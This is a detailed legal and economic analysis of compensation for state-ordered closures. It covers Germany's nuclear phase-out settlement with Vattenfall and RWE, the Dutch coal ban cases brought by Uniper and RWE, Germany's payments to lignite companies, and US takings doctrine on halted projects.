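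Krümmel had 88,245 GWh of its allowance left in August 2011, and Vattenfall's half was 44,123 GWh. Vattenfall could still use 3,100 GWh through its 20% stake in another plant, Brokdorf, which left 41,023 GWh. PreussenElektra agreed to buy 13,000 GWh of this at €13.92 per MWh, and the state added €19.30 per MWh to bring the price to €33.22. For the other 28,023 GWh at Krümmel and for 7,333 GWh at Brunsbüttel, the state paid the full €33.22 per MWh. Including PreussenElektra's €181 million, Vattenfall was due about €1.61 billion for its allowances, somewhat more than the figure usually quoted.

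The ministry calculated the €33.22 from spot and futures prices for electricity, assuming that a plant sells partly on each market. It then subtracted the costs of an actual nuclear plant, discounted the yearly cash surpluses to a present value and allowed for tax. According to Vattenfall, the calculation used the revenues obtainable from 2019 to 2022 and was meant to give it and RWE what PreussenElektra could earn by generating the same electricity. An accounting firm hired by the government found the method consistent and the result appropriate.

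The price was 19% above the 2019 price of €27.83, at which RWE would have received about €721 million, or €140 million less. But €27.83 is a poor guide to what the allowances were worth. Vattenfall was under pressure to sell, and PreussenElektra paid the money to the Krümmel company, of which it owned half, so its real cost was arguably nearer half the price, or €13.92. That was also the most PreussenElektra would pay in 2021.

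PreussenElektra gained more than its €42.5 million in compensation. The parties treated 37,000 GWh that it had already bought from Krümmel as part of its own share, and the Krümmel company had to refund the purchase price without interest.

Germany paid for frustrated investments separately, in lump sums rather than at a price per unit. EnBW, PreussenElektra and RWE had applied for about €280 million under the 2018 amendment and settled for €142.5 million. The contract does not specify which items the government accepted. These payments were the only compensation connected with the 2010 lifetime extension and made up less than 6% of the total.

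### What the companies gave up

In return, the utilities gave up every claim, known or unknown, connected with the 2011 and 2018 laws, whether under German, EU or international law. They agreed to end all pending cases, to bring no new ones against the 2021 amendment, and to keep their subsidiaries from doing so. A company that breaks the promise not to arbitrate loses its compensation and must repay with interest whatever it has received. If a company later cannot use even the allowances it kept, it gets no further compensation. The companies can still sue to enforce the contract.

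The utilities' damages suits over the three-month moratorium of March 2011 had already ended, so the waiver did not have to cover them. E.ON had claimed about €380 million, EnBW about €260 million and RWE about €235 million. In 2016 regional courts in Hanover and Bonn dismissed the E.ON and EnBW suits because neither company had challenged the shutdown orders at the time. German law generally denies damages to an owner who could have averted the loss by going to court but did not. RWE had a stronger claim because it had challenged the shutdown of its Biblis plant in court and won. But the utilities dropped their remaining moratorium suits as part of a wider deal, negotiated in late 2016, under which the state took over nuclear waste storage.

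### Vattenfall's two arbitrations

Vattenfall had first taken Germany to ICSID over environmental conditions that Hamburg attached to the company's coal plant at Moorburg. The parties settled, and the case closed with ICSID's *Award of the Arbitral Tribunal* (2011), dated 11 March 2011, the day of the Fukushima accident. According to *Vattenfall vs. Germany I*, a campaign group's account, Hamburg dropped its additional requirements and issued the permits, and nobody has disclosed whether Germany also paid. The plant opened in 2014. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken EU environmental law by authorising the plant without ensuring that its water use would not harm protected fish.

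The nuclear case began in May 2012, when Vattenfall and its German subsidiaries claimed €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector. UNCTAD lists indirect expropriation and unfair treatment among the alleged breaches. *A Battle on Two Fronts* (Páez-Salgado, 2021) reports that Vattenfall sued at ICSID and in Germany's constitutional court at the same time because it did not want to wait years for the court before turning to ICSID. The constitutional court ruled first.

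The tribunal held hearings on jurisdiction, merits and damages in 2016 but never issued a final award. Germany argued that EU law barred a company from one member state from bringing such a case against another member state, but the tribunal rejected the objection on 31 August 2018. Germany then tried to have all three arbitrators disqualified and failed in both 2019 and 2020, according to the case summary *Vattenfall AB and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*.

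At a further hearing on damages in November 2020, Germany and Vattenfall argued over the constitutional court's new order. Germany had said that the 2018 amendment left Vattenfall with nothing to claim. Vattenfall replied that this argument no longer held because the amendment had failed, and that it needed the arbitration because it still had not been compensated. Germany objected that Vattenfall was inflating its damages by relying on earlier price expectations.

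The parties suspended the case in March 2021, and the tribunal recorded its discontinuance on 9 November. By late April, Germany had spent €25.5 million on its defence, including €8.8 million on forensic accountants. It recovered none of this, because each side bore its own costs.

Germany's constitution already required the state to compensate Vattenfall, and the parties based the payment on the volumes and prices in that domestic dispute. The payment equalled 30% of Vattenfall's claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, but that percentage was not how the amount was set. The contract contains no admission that Germany broke the treaty, and the parties recorded their disagreement about whether EU law allowed such arbitrations at all. The settlement shows that both sides preferred its terms to continued litigation, but the question of whether a nuclear phase-out breaches the treaty remains open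 because the tribunal never ruled on it.

### Did Germany pay too much?

The energy economist Wolfgang Irrek made the most detailed criticism. In *Zur Höhe der Ausgleichszahlung für nicht mehr verstrombare Strommengen* (2021), he estimated an average electricity price of €43.11 per MWh and subtracted cash costs of €27.52, taken from Brokdorf's accounts. That left a pre-tax loss of €15.59 per MWh, less than half of what the government paid. At that price, the state would have paid just under €1 billion for allowances instead of €2.29 billion, assuming PreussenElektra had still bought its 13,000 GWh.

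Irrek called his figures a rough estimate, and they probably understate the loss. He averaged electricity prices from August 2011 onwards, although the relevant prices were those PreussenElektra could get from 2019. His costs may be too high because they come from 2011 to 2016, when operators paid a nuclear fuel tax that the state later had to refund. The government had not published its calculation when he wrote, so outsiders could do little to check the €33.22 figure. Irrek also pointed out that the court had objected to the conditions and limits of the 2018 compensation, not to its level. The 2016 judgment had expressly allowed compensation below full value, so a lower price might well have survived a challenge.

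Vattenfall called the compensation "conservative" but acceptable. Its main complaint was that the price included no interest for the ten years since 2011, but the ministry said the payments did take interest into account. The complaint is weaker than it sounds. If the price reflects electricity that an owner would have sold between 2019 and 2022, the owner would not have had that money in 2011, so a full decade of interest would overcompensate it. Environment minister Svenja Schulze said the state was paying much less than the utilities had originally demanded (quoted in Clean Energy Wire, *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*). That is true, but comparing the price with opening demands makes the deal look good for the state.

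In *Die Schlussrechnung*, Hans-Jochen Luhmann (2021) of the Wuppertal Institute, a German research institute, objected that the state compensated companies that could use too little of their allowances but collected nothing from competitors that gained by generating more. Part of this gain can be calculated from the contract. PreussenElektra bought 13,000 GWh at €13.92 per MWh, while the government valued the electricity at €33.22 per MWh, and taxpayers covered the difference of €251 million.

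Others suspected that the arbitration had driven up the price. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, thought that Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won, and that EU law might have made an award unenforceable. On that view, Germany could have afforded to lose the case instead of paying to end it. Luhmann asked why the payment would not reflect the leverage that only Vattenfall had. The ministry told parliament that the arbitration had no influence on the amount. The best evidence for the ministry's position is that RWE, which had no treaty claim, received the same €33.22 per MWh, although Vattenfall's leverage could have raised the price for both companies.

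## Long notice or paid closure in the Dutch and German coal exits

The German nuclear payments followed two changes of policy within a year. Germany and the Netherlands had more time to plan their coal exits. The Netherlands announced a distant closing date and offered no compensation, and its courts have so far upheld this approach. Germany negotiated with its lignite companies and agreed to pay them up to €4.35 billion.

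### A ban with ten years' notice

In October 2017 a new Dutch coalition promised to close the country's coal plants by 2030, and the law that followed took effect on 20 December 2019. *Climate Litigation and Responsible Business Conduct in the Dutch District Court* (Levashova, 2023) explains that the law set two deadlines. Plants that turn less than 44% of their fuel's energy into electricity had to stop burning coal on 1 January 2025. Newer, more efficient plants have until 1 January 2030. The law bans only the burning of coal, so owners may convert their plants to biomass or hydrogen. It provides no general compensation, but a minister can help an operator that proves the ban harms it disproportionately compared with other coal operators. A heavy loss that all of them share does not qualify.

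Uniper's new plant is on the Maasvlakte, in the port of Rotterdam. Uniper's predecessor, then part of E.ON, applied for a permit in December 2006, received it in October 2007 and made the final investment decision in April 2009. The plant cost about €1.6 billion, began generating in 2014 and officially opened in 2016. RWE also committed in 2009 to a new plant, at Eemshaven in the north, which opened in 2015. The companies had counted on about 40 years of operation, according to DutchNews' *RWE and Uniper lose damages claim for coal plant closure* (2022), but the ban leaves them about 15.

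*Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*, published by the Dutch research and campaign group SOMO, put the claims at €1.4 billion for RWE and €1 billion for Uniper. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Uniper had never disclosed a figure. The €1 billion estimate is at least plausible, because if Uniper spread its €1.6 billion investment evenly over 40 years, €1 billion would remain after 15. RWE also wanted €62 million for Amer, an older plant that it had largely converted to biomass.

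### Why the district court refused payment

The Hague District Court rejected all the claims in three judgments on 30 November 2022. The companies had relied on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch courts apply directly. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase-out* (2022) sets out the five questions the court asked in the Uniper case: whether the company had a possession, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was lawful, whether it served the general interest, and whether it struck a fair balance between that interest and the owner's rights. A measure fails the last test if it places an individual and excessive burden on the owner.

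The state contested even the first question, arguing that uncertain future earnings are not property. The court disagreed because Uniper had secured long-term use of its site, partly through a lease. It dealt with the next three questions in a paragraph each, and the outcome depended on the fair balance.

The judges classed the ban as a regulation of property rather than an expropriation, which would have entitled Uniper to compensation. Uniper would keep its site after 2030 and had already announced non-coal plans for it. Based on the technical reports, the court accepted that the site had other uses. Nobody could be sure that biomass or anything else would be profitable, but the court saw uncertain returns as a normal feature of energy markets. It also thought the long transition period gave the owners enough opportunity to make up for their losses.

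The companies' best argument was that the government had invited them to build. The court found that ministers had often supported modern coal plants, but always on condition that the plants fitted Dutch climate commitments. Levashova describes a further difficulty for RWE, which had promised large emission cuts through biomass and carbon capture and received subsidies, but had not delivered the cuts. The companies also could not rely on their permits under the EU emissions trading system, which requires a plant to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits.

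### What Uniper should have foreseen in 2009

The Hague Court of Appeal heard the appeals over all three plants together in January 2025. On 24 June it ruled against Uniper over the Maasvlakte plant and against RWE over Amer. The Uniper judgment, Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025), is the more useful guide for other states because the judges assumed the worst case for Uniper's loss and still awarded no compensation.

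The court first asked whether the ban amounted to de facto expropriation. Under a Dutch Supreme Court test from a dispute over fur farming, a ban is not expropriation if the owner keeps any economic interest in the business's assets or any meaningful use of them, even if the business itself has to close. Uniper submitted consultants' reports to show that converting the plant would be unprofitable. The state cited Uniper's 2022 sustainability report, in which the company declared that coal had no future there but its plants did, and its plan for a 100-megawatt hydrogen facility on the Maasvlakte. The court found it too uncertain whether the plant would close at all, and even if it did, Uniper had a lease of more than 79 years on attractive port land.

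Uniper did win one point of fact. The state had argued that the ban would cause no loss because coal would be unprofitable after 2030 anyway, but the court held that the state had not proved this. The court therefore assumed for the rest of the judgment that the ban would force the plant to close, which would be a very serious interference with Uniper's property.

Uniper lost its claim because of what it knew, or should have known, when it took its final decision in April 2009. The evidence was mixed. In 2003 the economics minister had written that anyone considering a coal plant must be certain it could still run in fifteen years. But in its 2005 energy report, the government warned that a plant built then would last until about 2050, by which time it could no longer emit carbon dioxide. In June 2007 the environment minister told parliament that emissions from coal plants would eventually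 be incompatible with Dutch climate goals. She said investors had to include the cost of capturing and storing carbon in their financial forecasts, and she wanted capture to become mandatory within ten years. The Maasvlakte permit had no end date, but its text anticipated tighter limits on emissions. In 2008 Uniper's predecessor wrote that it expected full-scale capture at the new plant to be feasible by 2020, but the plant still has no carbon capture.

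No minister had mentioned a coal ban before April 2009, but the Gerechtshof Den Haag found that investors could still have foreseen one. The government had made clear that new plants were acceptable only if they drastically cut their emissions by about 2020. If carbon capture failed, for whatever reason, an investor had to expect the state to seek the same cuts by other means. Uniper argued that a measure was foreseeable only if it was based on a law already in force. The judges cited a European Court of Human Rights case holding that an Irish mussel company should have expected restrictions once the European Commission had started proceedings against Ireland, even though nobody had yet announced that the harbour would close.

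This reasoning could go too far, because governments have voiced concern about most hazardous industries at some time. If every such concern made every later ban foreseeable, the owners would rarely have a claim. The Dutch warnings were much more specific. Before investors committed money to new coal plants, ministers had told them what the problem was and approximately when it had to be solved. Uniper also conceded that the state had never promised to let new plants run to the end of their lives. The German nuclear operators were in a better position because parliament had written their 2002 allowances into a statute.

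### How much the transition period counted

The Dutch district court saw the ten years' notice as a real form of compensation, but the court of appeal gave it only "some weight". It accepted that parliament had chosen the latest date compatible with the country's climate obligations, and that Uniper could earn from the plant without restriction until then. But it thought the length of the notice mattered less than Uniper losing the use of coal some 15 years after opening the plant. Foreseeability weighed heavily against Uniper. A state that gives ten years' notice but gave no warning before the investment may therefore still owe compensation.

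Uniper also argued that the ban would achieve less than it seemed to, because foreign plants would replace some of the lost electricity and other polluters could use the emission permits Uniper no longer needed. The court accepted that these effects might exist but left the choice of climate measures largely to the state. It also rejected the complaint that the government had not properly studied the consequences for Uniper, because better research would not have created a right to payment.

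The Gerechtshof Den Haag also ruled on RWE's Amer plant, where conversion to biomass weakened the company's claim. RWE had acquired the plant in 2009 and converted it with €2.3 billion in state support. It ran on about 80% biomass when the law passed and entirely on biomass when the ban took effect for it in 2025. RWE argued that the government planned to end the biomass subsidy in 2027, after which only coal would be profitable, and the law forbade coal. The court held that if Amer closed in 2027, the main cause would be the end of the subsidy. Because the plant dated from 1993 and had a technical life until 2033, the court rated the interference as moderate at most.

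### How the treaty claims ended

Both companies had also started ICSID cases under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2021. The German state rescued Uniper in 2022, and the Dutch government told parliament that the rescue terms required Uniper to drop its claim. Uniper asked to end the case on 20 December 2022, and the tribunal closed it on 17 March 2023. RWE suspended its case after the Netherlands filed its defence, to find out whether Germany's Federal Court of Justice would treat the arbitration as admissible. That court ruled against RWE in July 2023, and the company withdrew. By then the two arbitrations had cost the Netherlands €5.4 million, according to SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* (2023).

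Neither tribunal ruled on the ban itself, so the Netherlands has won only under human rights law. Uniper also cited the treaty in its appeal, as a sign that the balance was unfair. The court set this argument aside because Uniper had not explained how the treaty's test differed from the one the court was already applying.

### What Germany paid for

German law requires coal-fired power to end by 2038. Most of the country's electricity from lignite, a soft brown coal, comes from two companies, RWE in the Rhineland and LEAG in Lusatia, in the east. In 2021 the government signed a contract with RWE and LEAG's owner, EPH, that provided €2.6 billion for RWE and up to €1.75 billion for LEAG. In return, the companies gave up legal claims over the phase-out, much as the nuclear operators did that year.

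LEAG's compensation covers the fixed extra costs of closing early, including support for employees who have to find other work, and forgone profits, calculated with an agreed formula, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag* (2025), from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the fixed part at about €1.2 billion. LEAG would receive the other €550 million only if its plants would have been profitable beyond their closing dates. This is sensible because Germany does not have to predict before signing how profitable coal will be in the 2030s, a question the Dutch state could not answer in court.

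The contract also needed state-aid approval from the European Commission, which opened an in-depth investigation on 2 March 2021. The Commission approved RWE's payment on 11 December 2023 and LEAG's on 18 November 2025, after the Bundestag had passed the necessary changes to the contract on 6 November. Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025) reports that the contract could not come into force until this second approval. The Commission's approval means that EU law permits the payments. It does not establish that Germany would have owed them without a contract, and no court has decided that question.

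Germany used auctions for hard coal. Owners bid the payment per megawatt they would accept to stop burning coal, up to a maximum that fell over time. The state could order plants that remained after the last round to close without payment, so owners who held out for more risked getting nothing. Vattenfall's bid for its Moorburg plant, the subject of the company's first arbitration against Germany, succeeded in the first round in 2020, only a few years after the plant opened.

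### Notice, money and the cost of waiting

| Plants | State's commitment | End of coal use | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniper, Maasvlakte | 2019 law | 2030 | none |
| RWE, Eemshaven | 2019 law | 2030 | none awarded in 2022 |
| RWE, Amer | 2019 law | 2025 | none |
| RWE, Rhineland lignite | 2021 contract | 2030, originally 2038 | €2.6 billion |
| LEAG, Lusatian lignite | 2021 contract | 2028 to 2038 | up to €1.75 billion |

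LEAG received more compensation than Uniper even though it had longer notice. According to Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion compensation for early coal plant closures*, LEAG's plants close in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038, the last of these dates being about 17 years after the contract was signed. Germany was paying for the companies' consent and for help to their workers as well as for lost years of operation. It may well have paid more than a court would have ordered, but the Dutch judgments cannot show whether it did, because they depend on what Dutch ministers had told investors before 2009.

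Under the Dutch approach, plants also go on emitting until the ban takes effect. The government tried to reduce these emissions by capping coal plants at 35% of their possible yearly emissions from 2022, as Natuur & Milieu's *Kolenstop voor het klimaat* describes. The cap came at much shorter notice than the ban, and the government did draw up compensation rules for it. It later lifted the cap. The consultancy CE Delft then studied the effects of restoring the cap or bringing the ban forward in *Beleid kolencentrales tot 2030* (2022). It expected high gas prices to keep the coal plants busy from 2023 to 2029, so either step could cut emissions considerably, but it also had to count compensation for the owners as a cost.

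## When a US halt counts as a taking of property

Dutch judges asked whether the coal ban struck a fair balance, and German judges could send a defective law back to parliament for repair. American courts have less discretion. Under the Fifth Amendment, the owner is entitled to full market value if the halt took its property, and otherwise to nothing. Courts apply a series of tests to decide whether a halt took property, and most owners of halted projects would fail one of them. Since 2024, however, rulings on an eviction moratorium and a banned rifle accessory have made it easier to claim compensation for orders that turn out to be unlawful.

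### What the owner must own

The Fifth Amendment protects only property rights that some other law already recognises, so the owner has to identify such a right. *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Court of Federal Claims ruling on a rifle accessory, discusses this requirement in detail. Land, equipment and contracts generally qualify as property, but permits seldom do.

That ruling cites *Mitchell Arms* (1993), in which the federal firearms bureau, ATF, had revoked a company's permits to import rifles from Yugoslavia. The company still owned the rifles, but the appeals court treated permission to import them as a "collateral interest" that the Fifth Amendment did not protect. Similar reasoning applies to most revocable licences. If the law that creates a permit also lets an agency cancel it, the holder never owned a permit that was safe from cancellation. An owner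 in this position is better off claiming for the plant, which is certainly property, but must then show that the government took it.

Companies that depend on someone else's project have weaker claims. Huntleigh, an airport security company, lost its contracts with airlines when the federal government took over the work after the September 2001 attacks. The contracts were property, but the new law was aimed at the airlines' responsibility for security, so Huntleigh could not recover its loss. In *Taylor* (2020), a couple had leased land beside an Air Force base to a wind-farm developer. The Air Force suggested to the developer that the project would not get aviation clearance, and the developer used its option to end the lease. The couple lost their claim because they had no contractual right to keep the developer there. Under these precedents, a supplier to a halted pipeline would rarely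 have a takings claim of its own.

Whether patents are property protected from takings is less settled. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims held in June 2026 that they are. The government had relied on a 2018 Supreme Court decision that let the patent office cancel patents, but the justices had expressly warned against reading it as a ruling on takings. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, still considers the question open, partly because the appeals court ruled against a patent owner in 2006. There is firmer legal support for protecting trade secrets, which matter more to AI developers.

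### Why closing a mine is not seizing it

The government must pay if it occupies property, seizes it or forces the owner to let others in, even briefly. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Cedar Point* (2021) to a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Much depends on the form of the measure. In *Horne* (2015), the government had to pay for raisins that it made growers hand over, but banning the sale of the same raisins would not have been a physical taking, even if it cost the growers just as much.

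A halt usually resembles the sales ban. The closest industrial precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In 1942 the United States was short of copper, mining machinery and skilled miners. The War Production Board, which controlled wartime supplies, had already given gold mines the lowest priority for equipment. On 8 October it ordered all but the smallest gold mines to stop operating within 60 days, hoping that their workers would move to copper mines, but few did. The order stayed in force for nearly 33 months, until 30 June 1945.

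The Court of Claims found the order arbitrary and held that six mining companies were entitled to compensation. Its chief judge, dissenting in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, conceded that Congress had not authorised the clause that closed the mines, but thought that other, valid clauses on the use of scarce materials would have closed them anyway. The government estimated that it could owe $30 million to $60 million.

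The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision and awarded nothing. The government had not occupied the mines, taken over their equipment, or forced owners to sell machinery or miners to change jobs. Officials had considered the problem carefully and chosen a reasonable response, even if it achieved little. The Court therefore treated the owners' losses as incidental to lawful regulation. It contrasted the case with *Pewee Coal* (1951), in which the government had to pay because it had taken possession of a coal mine to avert a wartime strike.

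This reasoning depended heavily on the war, so a government that closes mines in peacetime could not rely on all of it, but the distinction between closing a business and taking it over has lasted. Three other companies had already lost in the Court of Claims because they could not show that they could have kept mining without the order. An owner whose plant was about to close for commercial reasons faces the same problem of proof.

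### Total loss and the three-factor test

An owner who cannot show a physical taking can argue that the halt has destroyed all economic use of the property. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a developer had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that the state must pay for such a total loss unless established property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. An owner whose property has lost 95% of its value cannot claim compensation under this rule.

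Few energy projects would meet this standard, because a closed power station usually still has saleable equipment, a grid connection and usable land. Such a claim by Uniper would probably have failed in the United States too, because of the company's port site in Rotterdam. It is also unclear how far the rule applies beyond land. The appeals court has sometimes applied it to movable property and has not decided whether it covers intangible property.

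Courts decide all other regulatory takings claims by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could still earn a reasonable return from the station.

Courts measure a regulation's economic impact by how far it reduced the property's market value. The loss usually has to be very large. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court cited earlier cases in which owners had received nothing after losing 75% or more.

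The *investment-backed expectations* factor concerns what the owner could reasonably count on when it spent its money. A company that entered a heavily regulated industry, or built before it had all its permits, has a weaker claim. The Dutch court similarly asked what Uniper should have foreseen in 2009, but in the United States foreseeability does not automatically decide the case.

*Character of the action.* Musser says the meaning of this factor is often mysterious. Roughly, the owner's claim is stronger if the measure resembles a seizure and weaker if it is a general rule that spreads burdens across an industry. Revoking one company's permit is therefore riskier for the government than passing a phase-out law for a whole industry.

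Owners rarely win under this test. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, surveyed more than 200 state-court cases and found that owners almost always lost, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. The survey may understate owners' chances somewhat, since governments have good reason to settle the strongest claims, but a low probability is still the right starting estimate.

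### How courts count a temporary loss

A government that temporarily halts a project may still owe compensation after it lifts the order. *First English* (1987) concerned a Los Angeles County ban on rebuilding on a flood plain, imposed after a flood destroyed a church's camp there. The Supreme Court held that if a regulation has already taken all use of a property, the government must pay for the period in which it did so, even if it later repeals the regulation. The Court did not decide whether the ban was a taking. A California court later held that it was not, and the church received no compensation.

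*Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) made it harder to show that a moratorium is a taking. A regional agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the lake. Landowners argued that losing all use of their land for that period counted as a total loss under *Lucas*. The Supreme Court disagreed because the land would recover value once the moratorium ended. It held that courts must consider the property's whole life and apply the *Penn Central* factors. Otherwise, the Court feared, governments would have to pay for ordinary permit delays, and planners would rush their decisions.

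How serious the loss looks depends largely on the period over which it is measured. If a power plant earns $100 million a year and the government stops it for 32 months, the owner loses about $267 million.

| Period used to measure the loss | Income expected in that period | Income lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 32 months of the halt | $267 million | $267 million | 100% |
| A remaining life of 40 years | $4,000 million | $267 million | 7% |
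| A remaining life of 5 years | $500 million | $267 million | 53% |

Buyers value early income more than late income, so the market value of the plant with 40 years left would fall by more than 7%. At a discount rate of 7% a year, it would fall by about 18%. Owners have had to bear far larger losses without compensation. The owner of an old plant has a better argument, because the same halt takes up much more of the plant's remaining life.

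Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, a long moratorium can still be a taking if the three factors support it, and the Supreme Court suggested that moratoria of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, counted almost six years without building, because a court order and a new plan had extended the agency's moratoria. He compared this to the government taking a lease on the land, for which it would have had to pay. He also warned that governments could avoid the *Lucas* rule by calling a ban temporary.

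The U.S. Court of Federal Claims addressed that concern in its June 2026 ruling, holding that the test is whether the government meant the ban to be permanent, even if a court later overturned it. Because ATF had banned the rifle accessory outright rather than pausing sales to study the matter, the court was willing to treat a ban of about five years as a total taking. This is one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case. The government cited *Bass Enterprises*, a 2004 appeals decision, against any such rule for temporary regulatory takings. For now, a government that announces a halt for a fixed period and uses the time to study the danger is in a safer position than one that announces a permanent ban and later withdraws it.

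### The plant that never received its licence

Allied-General Nuclear Services built a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. US law required one permit to build the plant and a separate licence to operate it. The company received the building permit in December 1970 and began construction two months later. In November 1971, after a court struck down many of the government's environmental review rules for nuclear projects, regulators let construction continue at the owners' risk.

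Over the next few years, officials became increasingly worried that foreign governments or terrorists could use recovered plutonium to make weapons. President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely in April 1977, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended most of the related licensing proceedings that December. President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981. The owners sued for a taking instead of asking the commission to reopen their application. According to the trial court in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, they wanted $500 million.

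The trial court ruled that the suit was premature because the commission had never finally refused the licence, and that in any case there was no taking. In 1988 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, agreed that there was no taking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which asked the Supreme Court to let that decision stand, summarises the reasoning. The appeals court held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and that the spread of nuclear weapons was such a danger. Separately, it found that the owners had built under a law that required regulators to consider national security before licensing a plant. Because nuclear technology was so new and frightening, the court reasoned, the owners could not assume that the government had given up its power to respond to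 unforeseen risks.

The owners also argued that officials had encouraged them to build. The appeals court acknowledged this "jawboning" but found no contract and no guarantee of a licence. NL Industries, which had built a costly fleet to carry used fuel to Barnwell, lost a companion case, *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988).

The decision is a strong precedent for the government when a company builds a hazardous facility before it has permission to operate. It is less useful against the owner of a plant that has run under a full licence for years, because that owner has already passed the review that Allied-General was still waiting for. However, the licensing law may also let regulators reconsider their approval. The same nuclear law requires the government to pay if it takes over a private facility and runs it, so Congress distinguished between occupying a facility and refusing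 it a licence.

### What the nuisance and emergency defences cover

The first ground in the Barnwell case is an example of the public-nuisance defence. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1887, when brewery owners claimed that Kansas had taken their breweries by banning alcohol. The Court held that a valid law against a use of property harmful to health, morals or safety was not a taking.

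*Lucas* narrowed this defence for total losses. A legislature can no longer avoid paying just by declaring a use harmful. It must identify a limit that nuisance or property law already placed on the owner. The Supreme Court gave the example of a nuclear plant found to stand on an earthquake fault. The government could order its removal without compensation, even if nobody knew of the fault when the plant was built. The example fits a halt based on a newly discovered danger at a particular site better than it fits Germany's 2011 phase-out, which followed a change in attitudes to a known risk.

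The defence has also had mixed results when the government orders people to give up their possessions. A trial court accepted it in the first suit over the rifle accessory in 2019, but the appeals court upheld the result on other grounds. In *Lane v. United States*, a similar suit in Texas, the judge had rejected the defence at an earlier stage, and the government then withdrew it.

The emergency defence covers cases in which officials must act at once to prevent a greater loss. Courts have traditionally let them destroy a building to stop a fire without compensating the owner. The Supreme Court extended this to oil companies' depots in Manila, which the US Army destroyed in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The defence is harder to apply to a halt that lasts for years, because an official who has had time to hold hearings and write a rule can hardly claim there was no time to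 arrange compensation.

### Orders the agency had no power to give

A government that loses a dispute over the legality of a halt might argue that it owes no compensation because the halt was illegal. It would say that if Congress never authorised the order, the official who issued it was not acting for the government and could not commit public money. The federal government made this argument about the Covid-19 eviction moratorium.

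The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords from evicting tenants for unpaid rent in September 2020. Congress extended the order by a month, and the CDC then renewed it several times. In August 2021 the Supreme Court found it virtually certain that the CDC had exceeded its powers, and the order ended. Landlords had already sued for compensation, but the trial court dismissed their suit in 2022 because the CDC had lacked the authority to issue the order.

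In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit revived the suit by two votes to one. The majority held that an order can be unlawful and still count as authorized under takings law. The government can therefore be liable if officials issued the order within the normal scope of their duties, for example while trying in good faith to carry out a statute. It is usually not liable if they acted outside their duties or against an express prohibition by Congress.

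In *Del-Rio* (1998), a takings claim over a refused drilling permit could proceed even though officials had allegedly misread the law, because interpreting the law was part of their job. In another case, owners blamed a taking on the expansion of a military base, but they lost because Congress had twice rejected that expansion. The CDC's order was closer to *Del-Rio* because the agency's job was to stop disease from spreading, the president had asked it to consider a moratorium, and Congress had extended the order.

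The Federal Circuit also held that the landlords had described a physical taking. The government cited *Yee* (1992), in which the Supreme Court upheld rent control for mobile-home parks because the owners had invited their tenants. But those owners could still evict tenants who did not pay. Under the CDC's order, landlords had to keep housing tenants they would otherwise have evicted, much as the farms in *Cedar Point* had to admit union organisers.

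The full court declined to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025). Judge Raymond Chen agreed with this outcome but wrote that both readings of "authorized" were reasonable and that the Supreme Court should choose between them. The government obtained extra time to appeal but let the deadline of 3 November 2025 pass, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025). In 2026 the two sides were negotiating a settlement for about 1,800 landlords, which a plaintiffs' lawyer expected to cost about $1 billion, according to Multifamily Dive.

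*Darby* helps the owner of a halted plant argue that an illegal order still counts as the government's act. But a stop order does not force the owner to let anyone onto its land, so the owner would normally still have to prove a regulatory taking, which is much harder than proving a physical one.

### The bump-stock cases

The other line of cases concerns bump stocks, accessories that let a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, ATF classified them as machine guns. Owners who did not destroy or surrender them by 26 March 2019 risked prosecution.

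The owners at first lost their compensation claims. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the appeals court held that nobody has a property right to be free from a valid interpretation of the existing ban on machine guns. The Supreme Court removed the basis for that ruling in 2024, when it decided in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns. The Court of Federal Claims then reopened the case. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas also let an owner of three bump stocks proceed with a claim, relying on *Darby* to reject the argument that an invalid rule could not be a taking.

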